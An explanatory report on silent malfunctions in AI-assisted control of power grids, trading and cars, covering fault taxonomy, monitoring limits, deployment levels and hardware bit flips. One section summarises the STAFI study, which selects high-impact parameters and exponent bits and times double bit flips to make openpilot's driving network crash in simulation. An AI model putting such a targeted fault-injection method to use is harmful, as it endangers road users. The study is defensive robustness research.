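# Silent malfunction in AI systems that run power grids, financial markets and self-driving cars

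## What does it mean for a control system to be wrong without knowing it?

A control system measures some part of the world, compares the measurement with a target and acts to close the gap. A household thermostat does this with one number. The AI systems that help to balance power grids, trade securities and drive cars use a great many numbers, most of them set by training rather than by a person. If one of those numbers goes wrong and no alarm follows, the system keeps acting on it. A silent malfunction is wrong behaviour that continues while the system and its alarms indicate normal operation.

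Suppose a heater has a target of 20 °C and a thermometer that reads two degrees low. The heater runs until the thermometer shows 20, when the room is at 22. The burner then cycles off and on as usual, the display shows 20, and the fault light stays off. *Modeling and Simulation of Operational Faults of HVAC Systems Using EnergyPlus* (Zhang and Hong, 2016) treats such an offset as an equal and opposite change of the target, so the low reading has the same effect as turning the dial up by two degrees. The energy bill doesn't reliably reveal the fault either, because the low reading wastes fuel in winter but makes the air conditioner stop early in summer, which leaves the rooms too warm and lowers the bill.

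The heater is part of a feedback loop. A controller sends commands to a process, sensors measure the result, and the controller uses those measurements to choose its next command. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, a guide to analysing hazards, add that every controller also has a "process model", its internal representation of what it controls, and that unsafe commands can follow when this model doesn't match the actual process. In one of their examples, a car is in Reverse but the controller's model has it in Park. Damodaran and Rowe (2019), in *Limitations on Observability of Effects in Cyber-Physical Systems*, show that even a complete and correct process model can stop matching reality while the system is running. A lift controller may have a correct list of the lift's possible states, running and stopped, and still have the wrong one recorded as the current state.

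A heater's process model is a single temperature. A trading program or a self-driving car stores much more, so this report uses the wider term "internal state" for everything a system stores and acts on: its learned parameters, its settings, its current estimate of the world, and its memory of past events and actions.

The loop itself helps to hide the heater's problem. The controller adjusts the heat until the reading is 20, so anyone who judges the heater by the gap between reading and target will find nothing wrong. Large faults are easier to spot. In a simulation in *Decentralized Thermal Control of Buildings* (2021), a thermostat stuck at 0 °C made the controller heat a zone at full capacity. A reading of zero is obviously implausible in an occupied building, while a reading of 20 matches the target.

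### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who study dependable computing distinguish between faults, errors and failures, words that are more or less interchangeable in everyday speech. Most of them follow the definitions in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or supposed cause of an error. In the heater, the worn sensing element is the fault, the stored value of 20 in a room at 22 is the error, and the overheated room is the failure.

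Whether an event is called a failure or a fault depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. If the system is the controller alone, the thermometer's failure is an external fault, which then puts an error into the controller's own state. People who disagree about whether "the sensor" or "the software" went wrong are often disagreeing about where the system's boundary is.

Many errors never become failures. The system may overwrite a wrong value before using it, or never use it, and a wrong decision may have little effect. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin* (Saad Saoud, 2026) simulated 30 days of ventilation in 20 building zones. One controller used carbon dioxide sensors whose readings drifted, and an ideal one used the true values. The two chose different actions at 2.59% of decision steps, and at 7.00% when the drift was eight times as strong,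 yet air quality, energy use and comfort hardly differed.

The set-up probably contributed to that result. The simulated drift went both up and down, and at the normal drift level needless ventilation (1.31% of steps) nearly balanced missed ventilation (1.29%). The heater's offset is always in the same direction, so it would not cancel out. The building was also invented and not calibrated against a real one. Still, the experiment suggests that not every wrong number does harm. Saad Saoud also warns that, close to a control threshold, a small measurement error can change an action and have disproportionately large consequences.

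How a system behaves after a failure matters as much as the failure itself. A fail-stop system halts. If the heater shut down whenever its thermometer malfunctioned, the occupants would get cold and call someone. Nobody calls about the heater whose thermometer reads low, because it keeps running.

The term "silent failure" has two conflicting meanings. Avižienis and colleagues use it for a failure in which all output stops, and they call a system "fail-silent" if it stops instead of sending out wrong data. They call wrong service without a warning an "unsignaled failure", which is the equivalent of silent malfunction. Recent writing on AI uses "silent" for wrong output without a warning. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in the infrastructure that serves language models, divides them into loud and silent. In the silent ones, the system returns the web's standard code for success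 and passes every routine health check, but the content is wrong.

Whether a failure is silent also depends on who receives the error signal. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) covers 22 incidents in one deployed AI agent system and counts at least 28 occasions on which an error signal existed somewhere in the system but never reached a person in a form anyone could act on. A faulty component's own status report is little help either. In every case that *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) examined, the failing component reported itself as operational, and the failure was discovered through wrong output downstream or an outside audit.

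In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) classified 36 publicly documented incidents by how they came to light and found that 53% were silent, meaning that only an audit, a complaint or a manual review revealed them, typically weeks or months later. The figure is rough, and the true share may well be higher, because court records, regulatory filings and published post-mortems contain only the failures that somebody eventually found.

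### Four places where a wrong value can sit

Where a wrong value sits largely decides how long it lasts and what could correct it. The examples here are invented.

The error can be in the learned parameters or the settings. For example, a grid operator's demand-forecasting model might have a wrong value for the effect of temperature, which makes its forecasts for hot evenings 4% too low. Restarting the computer does not help, because it reloads the file containing the wrong value. A person may have typed the value incorrectly, or the hardware may have changed it without reporting an error, a fault engineers call silent data corruption.

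The error can be in the system's estimate of its current situation. For example, a car's software places a cyclist one metre to the left of the cyclist's real position and steers accordingly. New sensor readings arrive many times a second and will usually correct the estimate, unless the software discards them as noise because they differ from it.

A control system's error can be in its memory of past events and actions. For example, a trading program buys 1,000 shares, but the confirmation goes missing. The program's ledger (its record of orders, holdings and cash) shows no purchase, so it buys another 1,000. New measurements alone will not correct the ledger. Someone has to compare it with the exchange's or the broker's records.

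A control system can also be wrong when its incoming data are accurate but stale or misread. A large battery's controller might receive an accurate reading of a wind farm's output that is ten minutes old, or read a figure in megawatts as kilowatts. Testing the instruments will not reveal the error, because they are working correctly. *RITE* (2026), which tests how AI shopping agents handle silent errors in the data their tools return, includes stale data as one type of error. In *Why Most AI Failures Are Systems Failures, Not Model Failures*, Vardhan (2026) lists data problems, including late inputs and format changes that silently break processing, among the failures that are most frequent and hardest to detect.

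Errors also spread through the system. A stale reading distorts the estimate, which leads to a bad action. The system logs that action, and later training on the log carries the mistake into the model's parameters. Fixing the data feed at that point does not correct the model.

### Causes, and why one check is not enough

A system can end up with wrong values in four ways. In an accidental fault, a part breaks or a stray event disturbs the system. In a mistaken change, someone with good intentions changes the wrong thing. Deliberate tampering is meant to cause harm. Finally, the world can change while the system stays the same, so parameters that used to fit no longer do.

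Accidental and deliberate faults may produce errors that look the same, but different checks work against each. A cosmic ray can flip a bit in a memory chip. Avižienis and colleagues note in their discussion of malicious faults that an intruder can do the same by heating the chip with a hairdryer.

Suppose the owner of the heater fixes a second thermometer of the same make beside the first, with an alarm that sounds when their readings differ. The alarm will sound if one thermometer drifts with age. It will stay silent if the installer entered the same wrong calibration for both, or if a tenant who wants a warmer room lays a damp cloth over the pair so that both read low. It will also stay silent if the room becomes a nursery that needs 22 °C, because both thermometers are still right and only the target is wrong.

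A second thermometer has the same limits as any duplicate instrument. Identical copies protect against physical faults if hardware parts fail independently, as Avižienis and colleagues explain. A persistent design mistake is present in every copy, so catching it takes a separate design. Tampering also undermines the assumption of independence. Two natural faults at once are less likely than one, but Damodaran and Rowe point out that a single attack can produce several effects, at times and places the attacker picks. A check that relies on a second instrument is therefore weak against someone who can tamper with both.

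An operator might compare a fingerprint of the settings file with that of the approved version every night. This would expose a damaged file and most unauthorised edits, but not a mistaken change that a manager had approved. It would also miss a change in the world that made the settings wrong, because the file would still match. Engineers call this kind of change drift when it is gradual. The data, or their relation to the outcome, shift until the model is less accurate. Engineers usually detect drift by comparing predictions with what later happened, which takes time and assumes that the record of what happened is sound.

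### Residuals, false alarms and delay

Most monitoring works by obtaining the same quantity in two ways and comparing the results. The residual is the difference between a sensor's reading and what the system's current estimate says that reading should be. For the heater, a simple calculation from the outdoor temperature and the burner's running time might put the room at 22 degrees. The thermometer shows 20, so the residual is two degrees, which is the first sign that anything in the heater is wrong. Finding it required the outdoor temperature. With one thermometer and no other source of information, no analysis could reveal the offset. Bajaj distinguishes failures of this sort, which no available signal can expose, from those that go undetected only because nobody installed a known monitor. Better algorithms will not expose the first kind of failure, though a new source of evidence might.

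Residuals are never exactly zero, even in a healthy system, because sensors are noisy and models are approximate. The monitor therefore raises an alarm only when a residual exceeds a threshold. The engineering text *Chapter 4. FDI Approach* notes that a residual below the threshold means either that the system is working properly or that it has a fault this test cannot detect.

Setting the threshold is a trade-off. At three degrees, the monitor never catches the heater, while at half a degree it catches the heater but also sounds false alarms whenever the sun comes out or a dozen guests arrive. People who hear enough false alarms stop listening. *Multi-PCA based Fault Detection Model Combined with Prior knowledge of HVAC* (2019) tested a fault of about this size, adding an offset of about 1 °C to one temperature sensor and running a conventional statistical monitor over 1,032 samples. The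 monitor flagged 7.36% of them, and an operator could easily have taken those scattered alarms for noise.

A monitor can detect errors more reliably by waiting for more readings. A thousand readings that are all out in the same direction are much stronger evidence of an error than one reading that is two degrees out. But waiting adds to the detection delay, the time between the start of an error and the alarm or human discovery. This delay can be long even when many people are watching. In March 2023, developers noticed that OpenAI's model GPT-4 had begun to behave differently with no announced update. By Bajaj's account, they found out from one another on forums about 168 hours after the change began, and no monitoring alert had fired.

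Whether a monitor detects an error also depends on how the error develops over time. Zhang and Hong distinguish between constant offsets, sudden offsets and drift. A monitor that looks for jumps will catch a sudden offset. It will miss a thermometer that has been wrong since installation, because there is no earlier, correct behaviour to compare with, and it will also miss one that drifts by a tenth of a degree a month.

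This kind of failure doesn't require AI, and the heater has none. Several incidents in later sections involved ordinary software with no learned components. They are included because the mechanism is the same, in that a system acts on a wrong stored value and no alarm is raised. Bajaj similarly counts the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system as an AI failure, although it was conventional software. Its false discrepancies led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people who ran post office branches. Vardhan goes further and argues that most failures of AI systems start outside the model, in data pipelines, settings and operations. That is an engineer's opinion and isn't based on a count of failures, but it fits the four places above, of which only the learned parameters are specific to AI.

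Errors in learned parameters are harder to spot. An engineer who finds a heater's target temperature set to 200 °C knows at once that something is wrong. But if a neural network has a parameter of 0.0143 that should be 0.0413, no one can tell by looking at it, because no one ever knew the right value.

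## How much do AI systems control in grids, markets and cars today?

The harm a wrong parameter can do depends on what its system may do without human approval. Some learned models only give advice, which a person accepts or rejects. Others act on their own within limits that people have set, such as a maximum order size, and a few act with nobody supervising the individual decisions. The popular belief that AI already runs power grids, stock markets and cars is about right for a few thousand robotaxis, mostly wrong for the American grid, and hard to check for markets.

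Automatic control is also much older than AI. A protective relay disconnects a short-circuited power line within a fraction of a second, without human approval, and a conventional relay uses no machine learning. A high level of automation in a sector is therefore weak evidence that the sector relies heavily on AI.

### Power grids

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages about 90% of the state's electric load. Every few minutes its dispatch program, SCED, calculates how much each power station should generate and what the electricity should cost. SCED is conventional optimisation software, which solves equations that engineers wrote.

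According to ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), the Texas grid operator uses one learned model to forecast how much charge the state's batteries will hold, and another to forecast the demand of large flexible loads, which are big customers that can vary how much power they take. Both models forecast two hours, a day and a week ahead, and update every hour. Staff read the results in a web tool for analysing problems in the electricity market, so a person sees a bad forecast before it affects anything else.

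Each forecast is an average over seven kinds of model, with a separate neural network for some extreme weather. Averaging reduces the effect of a fault in one model, but not of an error that all seven share. ERCOT describes much of its own data as incomplete, inconsistent and hard to access.

In the Texas market, machine learning may eventually catch more silent errors than it causes. ERCOT traced most of its pricing anomalies to wrong input data for SCED. It searches for these anomalies with hand-written rules, which is slow, and some problems could go unnoticed for more than six months. In August 2025 it was developing a machine-learning detector to find them sooner. Using language models to recommend emergency measures, such as cutting off some customers to save the rest of the grid, was still only a possibility. ERCOT's survey of the wider industry lists reinforcement learning (training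 by trial, error and reward) only as a possible way to control frequency and voltage.

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) runs most of the state's grid and coordinates reliability across much of the western United States. It uses language-model agents to review requests for planned outages, which take a power line or power station out of service, usually for maintenance. Outages that clash can leave the grid short of capacity, so each request needs checking against the others.

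According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, CAISO's operators were still testing four AI agents one at a time in July 2025 because such systems can hallucinate, or state false things as fact. CAISO's *California ISO 2025 year in review* (2025) still described the tool as a pilot. By mid-2026 it was in live use, according to Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (2026). Every night the agents review more than 500 next-day outage requests in under eight minutes, compare them with past cases and flag anomalies for the morning staff. Another agent watches critical outages continuously and raises alerts.

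The agents' output is still advice. CAISO promised in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* that operators would keep the final decision, and Khuhro reports that reviewers see the evidence behind each recommendation. Khuhro is a senior vice-president of OATI, which built the tool with CAISO, and the article gives figures for speed but none for errors. When asked how to test for critical events that a model misses, practitioners on Khuhro's panel recommended comparing it with older methods and keeping people as a second line of defence. That defence is weaker than it sounds because people are most likely to miss the requests that the software wrongly left unflagged. Reviewing the requests takes about 40 hours of analyst time per day of outages, and a team that rechecked everything the agents had passed would save none of that time.

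Other assistants are at an earlier stage. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body that works with utilities, has an application called aLLarMa that answers plain-English questions about alarms. Anyone can test it for free, and the 2026 version adds basic suggested actions (EPRI, 2026). The National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US government laboratory, is developing tools for control rooms that may receive 1,000 alarms an hour. In a demonstration in Kroposki's *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, the assistant detects that the grid's frequency is falling, proposes changing the generators' output and waits for the operator to approve or reject the change. If the assistant has misread the grid, the operator's decision is the last check before the error affects equipment.

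Kroposki expects future control rooms to automate more, especially in emergencies. A learned model is least likely to have been trained on relevant examples of these situations. In *Control Room of the Future*, a presentation from the same laboratory, Choi (2026) lists obstacles that include extreme cases missing from training data and confidentiality agreements that keep operating data from AI developers.

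No learned model in these examples sets a generator's output or a line's voltage by itself. But the examples are all American, so they don't show what grid operators in China or Europe allow.

### Financial markets

Trading became increasingly automated long before the current wave of AI. A pension fund that wants to sell 100,000 shares may hand the order to an execution algorithm, which splits it into small pieces and spreads them over the day to avoid pushing the price down. The trader sets the total, the deadline and the lowest acceptable price, and the program determines the rest without anyone approving the individual orders. The program may use only fixed rules, with no learned parameters.

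Machine learning is often used a step earlier, to forecast how a price will move over the next minute or the next month. Depending on the firm, the same forecast may go to a portfolio manager, who decides what to do with it, or straight into a program that trades. Inspecting the model won't reveal which, because that depends on the software and permissions around it.

Agents built on language models are newer. They can read news reports and company accounts, query databases and write recommendations. They can also place trades if they have access to a brokerage account. Any notes they keep on past trades are another record that can contain errors.

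The share of trading done by algorithms is a poor measure of AI use, because it includes simple programs such as those that split a pension fund's large order into smaller ones. Public evidence is also thin. Trading firms have good reason to keep their models secret, since a forecast that competitors can copy soon stops making money, and there is no public count of trading models like the vehicle counts in recall notices. Software clearly trades without approval for each order, but outsiders can't say precisely how much of that software uses machine learning.

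### Cars

The evidence is much better for cars. Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5 under J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE International. At Level 1, the car helps with either steering or speed. At Level 2, it handles both, but the driver must watch the road throughout. A Level 3 car drives itself in certain conditions, but the person must take over when the system signals. A Level 4 car needs no driver as long as it stays within a defined area and set of conditions, and Level 5 would remove those restrictions.

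Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system despite its name. The US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), calls it "partial automation", which is Level 2. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened the current stage of a federal investigation, estimates that 3,203,754 Teslas have FSD. The previous stage, which began in October 2024, covered an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles, according to NHTSA's records.

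Those numbers count cars that can run FSD, and the number that run it on a given day must be smaller. Tesla sells FSD by subscription, at $99 a month in the United States. In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla which vehicles had an active subscription and how many miles they drove in each mode (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026).

Driverless cars are far fewer. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs robotaxis with nobody at the wheel, and its recall notices give an approximate history of the fleet:

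- In May 2025, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2025) covered 1,212 driving systems, counting only those that had run software from before 7 November 2024.
- In May 2026 the number was 3,791, as reported in Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026).
- In June 2026 it was 3,871, counting fifth-generation systems alone, in NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026).
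- In November 2026 Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

On 3 September 2026, Tesla also put a small number of driverless Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin, Texas. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) estimates that there are 1,000 Cybercabs in total.

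For every Waymo robotaxi in the November recall, there are roughly 700 Teslas that can steer themselves under supervision. Supervision also works differently in a car than in a control room. At CAISO, a recommendation has no effect unless reviewers approve it. A Tesla with FSD engaged acts without waiting for approval, so its driver has to notice any mistake and override it in time.

Robotaxis have no such driver, but people still decide where they may go. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways after several had entered construction zones, and the company stopped freeway driving across the country, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Such limits can prevent later mistakes, but regulators act too slowly to stop one in progress.

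### How fast an error does harm, and who pays

In a car, an uncorrected error can do harm within seconds. At 100 km/h a vehicle covers about 28 metres a second, so a driver who needs two seconds to understand an alarm travels more than 50 metres before braking. In crashes that NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system failed to detect that glare or dust had impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact.

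Faulty software is easier to repair than the damage it causes, because an update can't reverse an injury. After a Waymo car drove into a flooded road on 20 April 2026, every affected vehicle had an interim update by the end of that day. Fox Business explains that this was possible because Waymo owns the whole fleet. Privately owned cars are harder to track. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know which Teslas had received an update to the system that detects impaired cameras.

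The people hurt may have had no part in choosing to use the system. In October 2026 a Tesla drove through a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had not confirmed that it was active (Digital Trends, *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, 2026). The California Highway Patrol says driver assistance does not relieve drivers of responsibility. A robotaxi has no driver to hold responsible, so the company that runs it is the obvious party to pay.

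Trading software can act faster than any self-driving car, sending many orders before a person has read the first. The direct damage is financial, which is easier to repair than a serious injury. But a completed trade binds the buyer and the seller, and exchanges cancel trades only in limited circumstances, so a firm that has bought the wrong shares usually has to sell them at whatever price it can get. The firm takes the first loss, and its clients and lenders may take further ones. A slightly wrong forecast does its damage more slowly and is harder to notice, because it might lose a little money every day for months, which looks much like bad luck.

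Grids work on several time scales. When supply and demand fall out of balance, the frequency changes within seconds, so fast protection has to be automatic. Advice about tomorrow's maintenance leaves hours for someone to spot a mistake and postpone the work. A wrong price in Texas could go uncorrected for half a year. An operator can recalculate a bill, but it can't give people back the electricity they went without during a blackout. Customers bear most of that loss, though they can't switch to another grid and have no say in which software the control room uses.

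## How can faulty hardware change a model's numbers unnoticed?

A faulty chip can corrupt a number it stores or calculates, even without a human mistake, an attacker or any change in the outside world. Many hardware faults crash the program or trigger an error message, but silent data corruption does neither.

A chip represents each bit (a 0 or a 1) as an electrical state, such as the charge in a memory cell, and anything that disturbs the state can change the bit. A manufacturing defect may hold a wire permanently at 0 or 1. Ageing slows transistors until a signal arrives too late and the next circuit reads the previous value. A dip in the supply voltage can briefly do the same. A high-energy particle, such as a cosmic ray, can leave enough charge in a cell to flip its bit, after which the cell works normally again. Engineers call this flip a single event upset.

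A processor raises an error only for conditions its designers anticipated, such as an instruction that doesn't exist or an attempt to read another program's memory. If a worn circuit adds 2 and 3 and gets 7, the processor raises no error, because 7 is a valid number. Only a second calculation would show that the answer is wrong.

### Memory errors and wrong arithmetic

Memory is easier to protect than arithmetic, because the data read from it should match the data written to it. Error-correcting memory stores a few extra check bits with each block of data and recalculates them whenever a program reads the block. The usual code repairs one flipped bit per block. It detects two but can't repair them, and three or more may go undetected.

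Check bits don't catch arithmetic errors, because the result of a calculation is supposed to differ from its inputs. If a processor produces a wrong sum, the memory calculates check bits for that wrong sum, and they match every time a program reads it back. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *TrainSDC* that a momentary arithmetic error also leaves nothing in the hardware for a later inspection to find.

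A flipped bit in a parameter held in memory affects every calculation that uses the parameter until the program loads a fresh copy, so restarting fixes the error. A nightly fingerprint check of the parameter file would not detect it, because only the working copy has changed. Restarting does not fix a permanent defect in the arithmetic circuits.

### One flipped bit in the number 0.5

The damage depends heavily on which bit flips. Neural networks commonly store a parameter as a 32-bit floating-point number, a binary version of scientific notation. One bit stores the sign, eight store the exponent and 23 store the fraction. The number's magnitude is 1.fraction × 2^(exponent − 127). For example, 0.5 is 1.0 × 2^−1, so its exponent field holds 126 (01111110 in binary) and its fraction bits are all zeros.

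| Bit that flips | Sign | Exponent | Fraction | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 01111110 | 000…000 | 0.5 |
| Last fraction bit | 0 | 01111110 | 000…001 | about 0.50000006 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0 | 01111111 | 000…000 | 1.0 |
| Highest exponent bit | 0 | 11111110 | 000…000 | about 1.7 × 10^38 |

Suppose every parameter in a network should lie between −2 and 2, and the software rejects anything outside that range. If faulty hardware changes a parameter from 0.5 to 1.7 × 10^38, the check catches the error immediately. It accepts a change to 0.50000006, which hardly matters because the difference is so small. It also accepts a change to 1.0, which is twice the correct value but looks like any other parameter.

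Xia and colleagues give the general rule for exponent bits, which are numbered from 0 on the right. Flipping bit j from 0 to 1 multiplies the value by 2^(2^j), and flipping it from 1 to 0 divides the value by the same amount. In 0.5, six of the eight exponent bits are 1, so flipping any one of them shrinks the number to somewhere between 0.125 and practically zero. Flipping the sign bit gives −0.5. The range check catches only one of the 32 possible single flips in 0.5.

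Tighter limits help, but they still miss errors that leave a value within the limits. *SAVE* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the correct output of one layer of a network must lie between 0.1405 and 0.4926. If the lowest exponent bit flips in an output of 0.2, the result is 0.4, which still passes.

### How often it happens, and what the errors look like

Memory bits flip often in some environments. Zheng and colleagues cite an average of 3,900 flips a day on some lower-end devices and about 16 million a day on one satellite. According to *Single Event Upset*, an article from the Belgian solar-physics centre SIDC, aircraft memory could suffer around 60 errors per hour per gigabyte during a solar storm on 11 November 2025. These counts include many flips that error-correcting memory repairs, and others in data that no program uses again.

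The best-known figures for wrong results that escape the hardware's own checks come from training large language models, which occupies thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) for weeks. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, report that silent corruption caused 1.4% of the unexpected GPU interruptions while Meta trained its Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 GPUs. Google's Gemini team estimated that silent corruption could affect training every week or two. The Llama figure excludes undetected corruption. Neither figure gives a rate for a single computer in a car or a control room, where there are far fewer chips but also much less comparison between them.

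Tung and colleagues, at Nvidia and Duke University, simulated a data-centre GPU down to its individual logic gates to find out what the wrong values look like. In each run they fixed one point in the circuit permanently at 0 or 1, ran one of 63 small test programs and compared the output with that of a healthy chip. Over more than three million simulator-hours, the runs produced about 25,000 cases of silent corruption and 28,000 in which the chip reported an error or hung. The simulated chip had error-correcting memory, but this doesn't protect against faults in the logic.

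Of some 600 million wrong values, 50.68% were zero and 48.31% were ordinary-looking numbers. Only 1.01% were infinities or "not a number", the code for an invalid result such as zero divided by zero. Software often screens for these special values, but that check would have missed nearly all of the errors.

Researchers who study bit flips usually flip one bit at a time, but in this simulation single-bit flips made up less than 40% of the flip events. Earlier reports on ordinary processors put the share at 72–98%. The flips were concentrated in the low-order bits and affected exponent bits least, so a slightly or moderately wrong value is more likely than the huge one in the 0.5 example.

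The percentages count wrong values, so they give great weight to faults that spoil many values at once. A fault in the control logic often corrupted 20–75% of the output of one processor block, mostly by preventing the calculation from running. The output memory then kept its initial zeros. In a program that reuses memory without clearing it, the same fault would presumably leave old results in place, which are much harder to recognise than a block of zeros. The study also covers only permanent defects, not errors caused by cosmic rays or voltage dips.

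### When a wrong number changes a decision

Meta introduced a measure of this risk called the parameter vulnerability factor, which is the probability that corrupting a particular parameter, or group of parameters, leads to a wrong output. Its engineers estimate the factor by repeatedly flipping bits on purpose and counting the wrong outputs. In a test on a recommendation model, they flipped one random bit during each calculation. When the flips were in the most vulnerable part of the model, near the output, 0.4% of results were wrong. With 128 flips per calculation, the share rose to 40%. The large tables at the model's input were much less vulnerable to a single flip, because each calculation reads only a few of their entries.

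The 0.4% factor is an average over random bits, so some bits may be more harmful than it suggests. In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), Zhao, Zhang and their co-authors at Louisiana State University searched for the worst ones. Their system, STAFI, targets Supercombo, the neural network in openpilot, a Level 2 driver-assistance product from Comma.ai. They explain that random testing is impractical for this search because a production driver-assistance system has over 53 billion possible places for a double flip.

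STAFI first estimates how much each parameter contributes to the accuracy of the predicted path and selects the 100 that contribute most. It then tries flipping their bits one at a time, keeps the flip that pushes the path furthest in a chosen direction, such as faster or further left, and looks for a second. In the simulator, it waits until a dangerous moment to apply both flips, for instance when the car is close behind another vehicle and gaining on it.

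The researchers ran 400 one-minute simulations of the complete method. The car came too close to the vehicle ahead in 42.25% of runs and left its lane in 76.00%, and 85.5% of runs ended in a crash. With no fault, the car came too close in 0% of runs and left its lane in 1%. With two randomly placed flips, those rates were 0.5% and 1%, and there were no crashes. Timing mattered less than the choice of bits, since the chosen flips still caused crashes in 80.5% of runs when they struck at a random moment.

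Zhao and colleagues report that STAFI found 29.56 times more hazardous faults than the best competing method. This figure is the sum of STAFI's two hazard percentages (118.25) divided by the competitor's total (4.00). It measures how well the search works, not how often a real car would crash. The comparison also favours STAFI, because the competing methods flipped only sign bits, while STAFI could flip exponent bits as well. The random flips were nearly harmless, but they too were limited to sign bits, so random flips in exponent bits might do more harm.

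The researchers chose double flips because ordinary error-correcting memory can repair one flipped bit in a block but not two. It can still detect two, and a car that acted on the warning could enter its fallback, a safer mode for when the system may be malfunctioning. The crash rates therefore apply mainly to cars that lack such memory or don't act on its warnings. The experiment does show that two wrong bits among millions of parameters can be enough to steer a car out of its lane.

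Corruption during training is a separate danger because a momentary error can end up in the saved parameters. Xia and colleagues trained two small language models and corrupted 100,000 intermediate values at 1% of the training steps. Some corrupted values made the training error jump, but later training largely undid the damage. Corruption in the values that determine which words the model attends to barely changed the training error at first but left the largest deviation at the end, so an engineer watching for sudden jumps would have missed the faults with the largest final effect.

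### The Airbus A320 case

The clearest recent example from transport involved an aircraft but no AI. On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230 from Cancún to Newark was cruising on autopilot at 35,000 feet when its nose dropped without a command. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. These details come from US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) text on the independent site NTSB Reports (2025).

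On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that, according to its analysis of the event, intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. The suspected component was the elevator aileron computer, which helps control the aircraft's pitch and roll, when it ran software version L104. According to *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2026-0134* (2026) from EASA, the European aviation regulator, an uncommanded elevator movement could, in the worst case, overload the aircraft's structure. Airlines had to go back to an earlier version, L103+, before the next passenger flight. Around 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, and by 1 December Airbus had fewer than 100 left to modify.

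Nobody has proved that a particle flipped a bit. According to SIDC, Airbus tested several explanations on a simulator connected to real aircraft parts and ruled out all but this one. SIDC also found that no solar proton event was in progress that day, which makes a cosmic ray from outside the solar system more plausible than a particle from the Sun. ICAO's *Responding to Space Weather (Solar Radiation) Vulnerability* (2025), a paper from the UN's aviation agency, describes solar radiation as elevated at the time but gives no measurements. In July 2026, EASA still called the computer's malfunction a "possible contributing factor".

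The event wasn't entirely silent either. The aircraft pitched down despite a pitch-fault message from the second of these computers. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* quotes the airline's report to the US regulator, which includes the message.

Particles strike the hardware whichever software is running, so if going back to the older version fixes the problem, whether a flipped bit reaches the controls must depend on the software. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, an engineer on a safety mailing list guessed that version L104 added a function and left its critical data unprotected. This is still a guess, but the protections the engineer had in mind, such as check codes and triple copies of important values, are standard.

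### Protections and what gets past them

Error-correcting memory is the usual first defence. Zheng and colleagues say it takes 10–20% more memory and reduces speed by 2–3%, and that many off-the-shelf GPUs don't have it. It doesn't detect arithmetic errors, and it can't repair bursts of bit flips in one block. When it detects damage it can't repair, the program may stop.

Their own system, SAVE, is a software alternative for small computers in cars, drones and satellites. It sorts the bits in a calculation into three groups by the effect an error would have. Errors in the first group hardly affect the result, so SAVE ignores them. Errors in the second would push a value outside its possible range, so a range check is enough to catch them. Errors in the third can do damage while the value stays in range, so SAVE either keeps calculations that depend on those bits in a small area of reliable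 memory or repeats part of the work on the main processor. After each layer, SAVE also copies the parameters back and compares them with a clean set. If they differ, it restarts from the layer where the error occurred.

In simulated tests, three adjacent bit flips reduced the accuracy of an unprotected image classifier to below 5%. With SAVE, accuracy held up under about 4,000 flips, and calculations took less than 9% longer. The tests assumed that no flips occurred in the main processor's memory, the GPU's registers and caches, or 6 megabytes of GPU memory. SAVE relies on these areas to protect the rest of the GPU's memory, so a fault in one of them could defeat it.

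Two processors can also run the same program in step while a circuit compares their outputs. This catches wrong arithmetic as well as many memory errors, and carmakers use it in small safety processors to help meet ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles. It takes roughly twice the computation. When the outputs differ, the comparison doesn't show which is right, so the system has to stop or switch to a fallback. A third processor allows a majority vote, but this takes about three times the original computation. If all the processors read the same wrong parameter, they will produce the same wrong answer and the comparison won't detect it. They may also fail together for other reasons, which a later section covers.

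Even equipment installed in triplicate depends on the software that chooses between its readings. In 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 pitched down violently over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people. According to SIDC, the aircraft had three air-data units, but a design limitation let brief false readings from one trigger the dive. Investigators considered a particle strike extremely unlikely.

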